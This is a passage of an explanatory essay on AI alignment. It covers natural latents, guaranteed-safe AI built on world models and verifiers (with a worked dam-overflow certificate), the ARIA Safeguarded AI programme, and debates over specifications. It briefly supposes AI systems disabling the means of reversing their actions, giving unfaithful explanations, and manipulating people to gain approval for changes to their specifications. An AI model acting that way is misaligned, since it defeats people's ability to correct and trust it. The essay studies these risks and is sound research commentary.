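That first instruction has to be right. Wentworth compares the task to teaching English to Korean speakers who don't realise they are supposed to learn a language. A dictionary that is 95% accurate might help someone ask for assistance, but "What should I say to convey this?" and "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" are easy to confuse and usually get similar answers. Suppose the vault's owner asks the system to check its definition of "safe". If the system interprets "check" as "give the answer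 the owner would accept", it will answer as the human simulator would and confirm a wrong definition. Clever use of the same data cannot remove the remaining errors, so the owner needs other evidence of what is true.

### Trial, correction and rare failures

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that the evidence can come from trying things. If bad translation were the main danger, developers could make AI systems slow and their actions reversible, start with tasks that people can check quickly, and allow more freedom as trust grows. Shah thought this might eliminate about 95% of the problems. Developers could then use that system to design one that eliminated 99%. If everything went wrong, they could unplug it and start again. He accepted that this would be much less reliable against a system that was optimising for the wrong goal, because it might disable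 the means of reversing its actions.

Wentworth doubted that slow, reversible systems could compete economically. He also expected most of the value of AI to depend on rare cases, so solving 95% of the problems would provide less than 10% of the value, and perhaps less than 1%. Trial and correction works worst when a translation nearly always gives the expected result, because the error rarely shows up. For example, a guard that interprets "keep the diamond safe" as "keep the pedestal looking right" behaves as expected until someone can swap the diamond for a good replica.

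Wentworth developed the point in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020). His first example was an insurer whose losses come mostly from rare, enormous fires. When commenters pointed out that real insurers' losses are limited, he replied that the usual problem is a huge number of unrelated rare failures, each with limited consequences. If a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a new problem, he counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. His count includes repeats and every ordering of the same six subsystems, but there are still about 1.2 billion different sets of six.

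Suppose a car fails on one trip in a hundred, and all 1.2 billion sets are equally likely to be the cause. A million trips would produce about 10,000 failures, and repairing all their causes would lower the failure rate by less than a thousandth of one per cent. If there were only 1,000 possible causes, the same trips would probably expose all of them. The dispute therefore depends on how many separate causes there are and how many of them one repair can fix. A large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and one commenter objected that real failures of such cars usually have simple causes, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it.

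Large technology companies also release software full of bugs, fix it as they go, and make a lot of money. Wentworth agreed, but said that such software doesn't have to be very reliable. His example of a company whose software did was Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader of American shares. In 2012, somebody accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real market. The company took 45 minutes to fix the problem, and by then it was ruined. The mistake was in deployment, which the company's tests didn't cover.

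Shah found the argument somewhat persuasive against his earlier claim that testing and reversibility would be enough if alignment were only a matter of translation. But he proposed failure-rate thresholds instead of an endless tail. A product that fails 0.1% of the time might win 1% of its market, one that fails 0.01% of the time half of it, and one that fails 0.001% of the time nearly all of it. Testing may reach the threshold only in some fields.

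He also expected AI systems to make stupid mistakes, some of them fatal, but thought that only a system competently pursuing the wrong goal could cause an existential catastrophe. Such a system would have to generalise well, so it would probably also handle rare cases well. Wentworth answered that predicting well is not enough, since a system with a perfect model of every molecule would still need a correct translation of what people want. He still put the chance of alignment by default at 20% or more. They eventually agreed that nobody can be confident alignment will happen by default, which is reason enough to work on the problem.

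### Concepts that different minds might share

Translation would be easier if every good model of the world contained the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which it disputes, as the claim that some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. If "diamond" is one of these summaries, a capable AI system would probably already have the concept, and people would only need to find it.

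Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

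Temperature is a good approximate example. When a gas is at equilibrium, we can measure either of two separate portions to learn the temperature of both. Once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion barely help us predict those in the other. Similarly, we can learn the spacing and orientation of a diamond's crystal lattice from a chip of either half. Once we know these and the temperature, the exact vibrations in one half help little in predicting those in distant parts of the other.

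With two parts, redundancy means that Λ can be recovered when either part is dropped. With more than two, the theorem requires each part alone to be enough to recover Λ, which is much stricter than being able to drop any one part. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a biased die give nearly the same estimate of its bias, but a single roll gives hardly any information about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the rolls as two batches of 500.

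### What the theorem guarantees

Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each model has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To prove that a natural variable is enough, suppose X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable. Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the values of Alice's variable computed from each are independent too. Those values are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if both are constant. Alice's variable can therefore take only one value once Bob's is fixed, so hers is a function of his. For the other direction, X₁ satisfies mediation because fixing X₁ leaves nothing about it for X₂ to predict, and the same holds for X₂ with the roles swapped. Bob could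 therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

Exact redundancy is rare, but the theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails is more common in each. The two batches usually agree, except when the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

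In the vault example, which concepts are natural depends on the choice of parts. Suppose the parts X₁ and X₂ are images from two cameras that always agree on whether there is a diamond and otherwise differ only by independent noise. The natural latent variable is "the cameras show a diamond". Either image determines it, and given its value, the images are independent. If a thief can fool both cameras, "the diamond is there" is not natural over these images, because neither image determines it. Bob could explain everything in the images without representing the diamond. Alice's concept of the diamond is guaranteed to have a translation only if the two models also agree about other parts of the world, such as the two halves of the crystal, and the concept is natural over those parts.

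When the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that a concept can be translated into any theory that makes the same predictions about the two parts and explains everything they have in common, even a theory nobody has thought of yet. But the theorem doesn't provide the translation, which could be a very complicated function, or make a system use the concept in its goals. Some concepts that people care about may not meet the conditions, and some pairs of parts have no useful natural variable.

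The assumption of equal predictions is hard to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes two agents who consider a pair of million-bit messages. One agent is almost sure that the second message copies the first, and the other is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. Both agents' natural variables satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but the first agent's variable contains the entire message and the second agent's contains nothing.

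One commenter thought this was right, since a short scientific paper can change how its readers divide up a subject. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the diamond's owner still has reason to worry, because a few decisive experiments in nuclear physics could have the same effect. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct latent variables that change less when the predictions change, but they call their bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

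### Evidence from trained networks

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) distinguishes the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that a particular kind of redundant information describes those abstractions. Most of the evidence concerns only the first.

Some of that evidence is encouraging. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) cites research in which networks of different designs and sizes learned very similar representations, even from different data. Wentworth and Lorell say that developers can often merge separately trained networks successfully. They also note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the babies had not already narrowed down what the word might mean.

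Other results show only a partial match with human categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) tested two early language models, BERT and ELMo, by training a classifier to sort its inputs into groups that were not defined in advance before giving a yes-or-no answer. Some groups matched familiar categories, such as names of people, but others did not match the standard labels, such as groups that separated large numbers from small ones.

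Similar representations could also result from similar training data, since people wrote most of the text that language models learn from. And two networks could have similar representations overall but differ in the one variable that matters to the diamond's owner. A more relevant test would be to take a network that predicts camera images, find the variable that best tracks the diamond, then train the network further on videos that include false pictures of the diamond. If the same variable still tracked the diamond and not its picture, that would be evidence that the concept had survived the change of model.

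## Two proposals for proved safety and the level each one specifies

Proving that an advanced AI system is safe requires a goal that covers people and much of the world around them, rather than a single diamond in a vault. A group led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse proposes stating such goals in terms of a mathematical model of the world. Adam Chlipala, who builds systems whose layers share a single proof, suggests that the goal might not need to mention people.

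### A specification, a world model and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. They expected advanced AI to make this feasible soon, by helping with the proofs and with the analysis of what neural networks compute. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a team that includes both of them, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

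- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification in that model.

The strongest evidence is a proof that the system satisfies the specification for every input. Weaker evidence may be a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier uses more computing power.

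Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this much assurance. If a self-driving car travels a million miles without human help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads like those where it was tested. The figure may no longer apply if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They cite bridges as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

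A guarantee that depends on a world model is also conditional on the real world behaving in one of the ways the model allows, which is what "safe relative to the world model" means. The model's variables are the observables, so the specification can't forbid a harm that none of them represents. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should overapproximate, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more, as interval analysis does for the values in a network.

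### A dam with a limit on the chance of overflow

Suppose a neural network operates the gate of a dam to generate as much electricity as possible. The reservoir is 60 metres deep. The specification requires the chance of an overflow during a 30-day wet season to be at most 1 in 1,000.

The engineers can't prove much about the network, so they add a monitor and a simple backup controller. The monitor measures the headroom, the distance from the water to the top of the dam. The season starts with plenty of headroom. If the headroom falls to 5 metres, the backup opens the gate fully and keeps control for the rest of the season. Ammann describes this combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme.

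The world model has one observable, the headroom *h* in whole metres. In the model, the water never rises by more than 1 metre a day. When the gate is fully open, the water rises by 1 metre with 20% probability and otherwise falls by 1 metre.

To prove the limit, the verifier uses the function V(*h*) = (1/4)^*h*, which equals 1 when the headroom is 0 and the dam overflows. While the backup is in charge, the average value of V on the next day is

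0.2 × V(*h* − 1) + 0.8 × V(*h* + 1) = 0.2 × 4V(*h*) + 0.8 × V(*h*)/4 = V(*h*).

So the average of V stays the same from day to day until an overflow. V is never negative and equals 1 at an overflow, so the chance of an overflow is at most the value of V when the backup took over. That value is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, which is just within the limit. The reservoir is too deep to run dry in 30 days, so the calculation applies throughout the season.

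The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. If the network keeps the headroom above 5 metres, there is no overflow, and if it doesn't, the backup takes over. Ammann calls functions like V "certificates". A certificate can be very hard to find but is much easier to check, so for complicated systems another neural network can search for one while a small, trusted program checks it.

This model of the weather is much too coarse, since the chance of rain isn't 20% every day. But the same certificate works if the chance of a rise, *p*, changes daily for reasons that the model leaves out, provided that it never exceeds 20%. The next day's average is (1/4 + 15*p*/4) × V(*h*), which is no greater than V(*h*) as long as *p* is at most 20%. The engineers therefore have to show only that *p* stays within that limit, which they can do without a model of the atmosphere.

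Overapproximation weakens the guarantee. Wet days tend to follow one another, so suppose *p* could be as high as 30%. The fraction in V then has to be 3/7 instead of 1/4, and the limit on the chance of overflow rises to 1.4%. To satisfy the specification, the backup would have to take over at 9 metres, which leaves less room to store water. If *p* could be 50%, a certificate of this form would guarantee nothing, however much headroom there was.

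The limit on *p* might also be wrong. If the engineers think there is a 2% chance of this, the overall chance of an overflow is at most about 2.1% (0.1% + 2%). A better proof can lower only the 0.1%. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a probability distribution over several world models, which makes such doubts explicit, but someone still has to estimate the 2%.

### Harms outside the model

Opening the gate fully may flood the town below the dam. The model's only observable is the headroom, so the backup controller would satisfy the specification while flooding the town. The engineers can fix this by adding the river's flow as an observable and limiting it. Other routes to harm, such as a landslide into the reservoir, a jammed gate or a hacked sensor, would each need a similar fix. A network trained to generate electricity within the specification may also cause extreme values in any variable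 the specification omits.

A useful model doesn't have to include all the physical detail, and including it all would make verification impossible. For the dam, a limit on daily rises can be correct without describing individual raindrops. However, the engineers must know which quantities to limit. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every relevant effect, but that requirement doesn't tell the engineers how to find the effects they have missed.

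Ammann proposes to check the model while the system runs, by comparing new observations with what the model allows. If the water rose by 2 metres in a day, the model would be wrong. With the gate fully open, six or more wet days out of ten would be suspicious, because under the model the probability of this is at most about 0.6%. Such checks can expose a false assumption about the headroom early enough for people to act, but they can't detect that the town is flooding if no sensor measures the river.

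Specifying that an AI system never does anything likely to harm a person requires formal definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general, though theoretical proposals exist. They suggest using definitions for particular settings, or several specifications at once. They also want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation.

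Ammann's plan includes limits on the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Floods that the system could not have prevented therefore don't count against it, but someone must define "nothing". Suppose the chance of an overflow is 10% if the gate stays shut and 0.05% if a human operator controls it. A system with a 0.1% chance has a hundredth of the risk of the shut gate but twice the risk of the operator.

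These difficulties matter much less for a dam than for a general-purpose assistant that can affect almost any part of someone's life. Tegmark and Omohundro may be right that only proof can guarantee that a system meets its requirements, but a system that meets its requirements can still be unsafe.

### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest project described here, the Safeguarded AI programme. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann is now its director, and Dalrymple is its technical advisor.

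ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs first. Ammann writes that AI has progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools that help general AI agents write and check proofs.

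It has also changed its first applications. ARIA cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority, though existing projects on physical systems could finish. The team on one of those projects interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. In a funding call that closed on 1 July, ARIA sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. By early December, ARIA had moved the programme into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, and its *Opportunity seeds* page still marked the programme as open.

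Ammann's main evidence that this approach can work comes from an earlier American programme. Its verified software, which included an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Software is also easier to capture in a world model than a town is, because engineers designed the processor and the programming language and can define them precisely. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be good evidence that the tools work, but weaker evidence that anyone can specify harm to people.

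The longer-term aim still includes energy, transport and medicine. Ammann expects that as AI agents write more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme funds ways for people to examine and revise them. It must also ensure that a proof applies to the system people actually run.

### Whether the goal should mention people

In 2026, Chlipala began a series of essays on alignment by asking why the goals of alignment should refer to human values. He gives two independent arguments.

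The philosophical one is that nothing singles out the level of individual humans. Cells make up people and people make up societies, and one could state a goal for AI from the viewpoint of any of these layers, with results that look bad from the others. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less central than people had believed. A writer 150 years ago might have thought it obvious that only their own race mattered. An AI system could have all our concepts and still need to know whose values to serve. In *An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment*, his second essay in the series, Chlipala asks whether it would be right to ignore aliens who were just like us but blue.

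Chlipala gives more weight to the engineering argument that the most complex specifications are the most likely to be wrong. A complex specification tends to require complex code, and both make the proof more complex. If a specification has *N* separate concerns and each can interact with every other, the proof may need about *N*² cases, or 10,000 for a hundred concerns. Chlipala compares people to an old software system that nobody designed to be understood, since evolution never favoured values that are easy to write as code.

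The proof could still include models of people. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains that when one proof covers both a program and its compiler, the final theorem no longer mentions the definition of the programming language. Chlipala suggests that an AI system could likewise build detailed models of people and prove that those models help it achieve some simpler goal.

The comparison with programming languages is weak because engineers can use a compiler's code to prove that it follows the language's definition, but nobody has the code for a person. A proof that relied on how people behave would have to assume that its model of them was accurate, which would put the model back into the trusted base. Chlipala acknowledges that people evolved rather than being designed, and suggests that formally verified AI scientists might compensate for this by studying them. Such studies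 could provide strong evidence for a model, but the proof would still depend on it. The alternative is to prove that the goal holds however people behave, just as the dam's proof holds however the network behaves, but few goals that involve people are likely to be provable this way.

A goal that doesn't mention people may also permit harm to them. Suppose the goal is only to prevent overflows, and the system models the townspeople's demand for water to help it plan. If an error in that model could cause an overflow, the proof fails and exposes the error. But the proof still succeeds if the model wrongly assumes that nobody camps beside the river, because campers don't affect overflows. The goal must therefore either include whatever people care about or reliably imply it.

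A simpler answer to the philosophical argument is that people set the goal for their own reasons. Chlipala accepts that people, for now, design AI and want what they want. That is reason enough to describe AI systems in terms that matter to people, whether or not that level has a special place in the universe, just as someone looking for a building describes it by its location. People can also choose to protect animals or blue aliens, so a goal that people set needn't be only about people. The writer of 150 years ago shows that people can be badly wrong about whom to include, but that is a reason to keep the goal changeable rather than to leave people out.

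### Individuals as units of computation

Chlipala proposes replacing "human" with a general description of an individual. An AI system would look for units of "well-integrated, internally well-aligned computation past a certain scale" and treat the largest such unit in a neighbourhood as an individual. A unit is well integrated if its parts cooperate closely enough that one can treat it as acting for a single purpose.

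The minimum scale is based on an argument about which civilisations could be working on alignment. Such a civilisation must have enough computing power to design self-improving AI but can't yet have set off rapid self-improvement, which would change the problem. Chlipala thinks this window is narrow, perhaps a thousand years. Evolution is slow, so the civilisation's members will probably be about the simplest that could have reached this stage. The minimum should therefore pick out present-day humans and similar beings elsewhere without naming either.

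The table applies the rule to several cases that Chlipala discusses.

| Unit | Enough computation? | Acts for a single purpose? | An individual under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | No | Yes | No |
| Half of a human brain | Perhaps | Yes, as part of a larger unit | No |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young child | Perhaps not | Yes | Uncertain |
| Company | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Large supercomputer | Yes | Yes | Probably |

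Chlipala regards excluding the child and including the supercomputer as possible mistakes. A lower minimum, or an allowance for predictable growth, might include children. The supercomputer is harder to exclude. He gives estimates of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for a human brain and 10¹⁸ for the Frontier supercomputer, so any minimum low enough to include the brain also includes the computer. He suggests that predicting how such machines will develop might show that including them is acceptable.

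The preference for the largest unit creates another problem. Companies fail the test because their employees have their own aims and carry out the company's strategy inconsistently. But if a company or government coordinated its members so tightly that it acted for a single purpose, the rule would count the organisation instead of its individual members, who may be the people who most need protection.

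Finding the individuals also leaves open how to treat them. Chlipala suggests that an AI system might reason from first principles about what beings of a given scale want, or follow a rule of non-interference that measures how much its actions disturb statistical patterns in those beings. If the rule measured only the size of the disturbance, curing a disease could count as much as causing one. The proposal is much shorter than a list of human values, but Chlipala accepts that turning its terms into formal logic would take a lot of work.

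### Whether most goals would produce individuals anyway

The third essay, *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, argues that the choice of goal may matter less than people fear. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. In a standard thought experiment, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the world, including people, into paperclips.

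Chlipala points out that paperclips can't respond to unexpected threats. A competent system would therefore also spread flexible intelligence through the territory it controlled. That intelligence would have to be local, because even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a threat might need a faster response. Minds so far apart would have to make their own decisions and would adapt to different conditions, so they would become distinct individuals even if they shared an ultimate goal. Protecting humans would still require some added deference to them.

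Commenters replied that such a universe might contain nothing that people value. The new minds could be constantly anxious or in torment if that made them better at protecting paperclips, or they might have no experiences at all. One commenter said they would prefer an empty universe to one full of miserable minds. Chlipala answered that evolution didn't share our values either, yet it produced us, and we matter. He added that features such as individuality and experience tend to arise because they are useful, and he asked for a definition of torment that doesn't depend on analogies with human brains.

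The essay gives a plausible reason to expect many minds, but their usefulness doesn't determine whether their lives go well, since pain is useful too. Humans would still need special protection, so some specification would have to identify them or beings like them.

### Specifications that stay open to revision

Chlipala wants to define the beneficiaries of alignment "once and for all". In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes an argument that first appeared in December 2025: no fixed specification of values is enough for robust alignment as AI systems gain capability and autonomy. Spizzirri argues that the problem starts at "closure", when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs.

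Spizzirri combines three philosophical problems. The first is that facts about what people do don't determine what anyone ought to do. Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction, following the crowd or misunderstanding the question, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. The second is that values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure. A system can keep a list of options that are each best in some respect, but to act it has to pick one, which requires a ranking that the values don't supply.

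The third problem is that AI systems change the world in ways that alter the meaning of a specification's terms. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the original specification doesn't distinguish between them. Consent can become ambiguous in the same way if users approve actions only because a system has cultivated their trust.

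Researchers have partial answers to each problem, but Spizzirri argues that the answers undermine one another. For example, it doesn't help to collect more data about people's choices if those choices reflect conflicting values, or to keep several objectives if the meaning of those objectives changes. Spizzirri concedes that this doesn't prove every fixed specification must fail, and thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

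The examples support the third problem best, and they resemble the coarse levels of abstraction in earlier cases. Once people notice the difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations, they can start recording it. The examples therefore show that specifications need revision, but not that people are unable to write adequate ones. The argument from conflicting values is weaker against a specification that only rules out disasters, because people who disagree about liberty and equality can still agree that the dam shouldn't flood the town.

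Revising a specification is also risky, because a system that can cultivate people's consent can also cultivate their approval for changes to its specification. Chlipala raises a similar worry that a system learning human preferences might manipulate people's social media feeds to provoke revealing reactions, and that nothing would forbid this until it had learned that people object. Some rules about who may revise a specification, and how, would therefore have to stay fixed or at least be much harder to change. Spizzirri favours systems that develop their values through continuing interaction with people, but says it is an open question whether anyone can build them.

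### What the three disagree about

The three positions largely agree about a lightbulb or a single dam, where a short, fixed specification may be good enough. For systems with wide powers to act among people, they disagree mainly about whether a formal statement can capture what matters to those people.

Dalrymple and colleagues think a model can describe people well enough to be useful, if the model is cautious and the specification sets an acceptable level of risk. Chlipala expects any direct description of people to contain serious mistakes and would rather trust a short, general statement. Spizzirri thinks a statement at either level will stop fitting the world as the system changes it.

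Suppose a campsite opens beside the river years after the dam's engineers finished their proof. A sufficiently cautious world model would already treat flooding anywhere on the riverbank as harmful. Chlipala's rule would count the campers as individuals without anyone adding them to a list, though it would still need an account of what harms them. Spizzirri would care most that someone can change the specification when the campsite opens.

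Part of this disagreement is about how much work it takes to redo a proof. A proof applies to the specification it was written for, so every revision may require a new one. When proofs took experts years, this was a strong reason to settle the specification early. Ammann's programme is meant to let people update models, specifications and guarantees together as they learn more. If AI agents can redo the proofs in days, people can keep revising a specification and still have a current proof, although they would have to review each new version as quickly.
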